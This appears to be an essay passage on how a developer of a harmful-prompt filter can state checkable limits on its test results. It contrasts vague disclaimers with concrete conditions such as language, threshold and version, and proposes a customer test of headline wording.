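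The usual reply to the objection is that a limit is useful only if it names a condition that someone can check. That is a good test for most of the sentences in a list of disclaimers:

| Disclaimer | Limit that someone can check | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Results may vary" | The rates apply only to prompts in English | A customer, by counting the languages in its own traffic |
| "Performance depends on configuration" | The rates apply only at a threshold of 0.7 | A customer, by looking at its settings |
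| "No filter is perfect" | The filter missed 20 test prompts, and the pack gives their template numbers | Anyone with the per-item records |
| "Past results do not guarantee future performance" | The rates apply only to version 2.1 | Anyone who can see the version number |

The people expected to check a claim's conditions need access to the relevant information. Customers who use the filter over the internet can't check the last condition unless the company shows them the version number or tells them about every change.

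Conditions for withdrawal also answer the charge of self-protection, because they can work against the developer. By promising to withdraw the figures after 25 wrong labels, the developer gives critics a way to prove it wrong, which a statement like "No filter is perfect" does not do.

Taken literally, however, the reply would remove some important warnings. Nobody can check how the filter will perform against a kind of attack that nobody has invented yet, but customers should still know that the test doesn't measure this. A developer can say so in one sentence after the checkable limits.

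The objection about memory is harder to answer, since a well-written limit doesn't help someone who never reads it. Zhu and Chang suggest pairing each headline claim with the nearest case that the evidence doesn't support. For the filter, that would be a harmful prompt from a 51st template. The website could say, "The filter blocked 480 of 500 prompts based on our own 50 templates. We haven't tested it on anyone else's." This puts the most important limit where people will see it and leaves the rest for the linked page.

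Zhu and Chang tested their protocol on a simulator rather than on readers, so their results can't show whether this pairing helps people draw better conclusions. A developer could find out cheaply by showing the old headline to 50 customers and the new one to another 50, then asking both groups whether the company had tested the filter on attacks written by outsiders.
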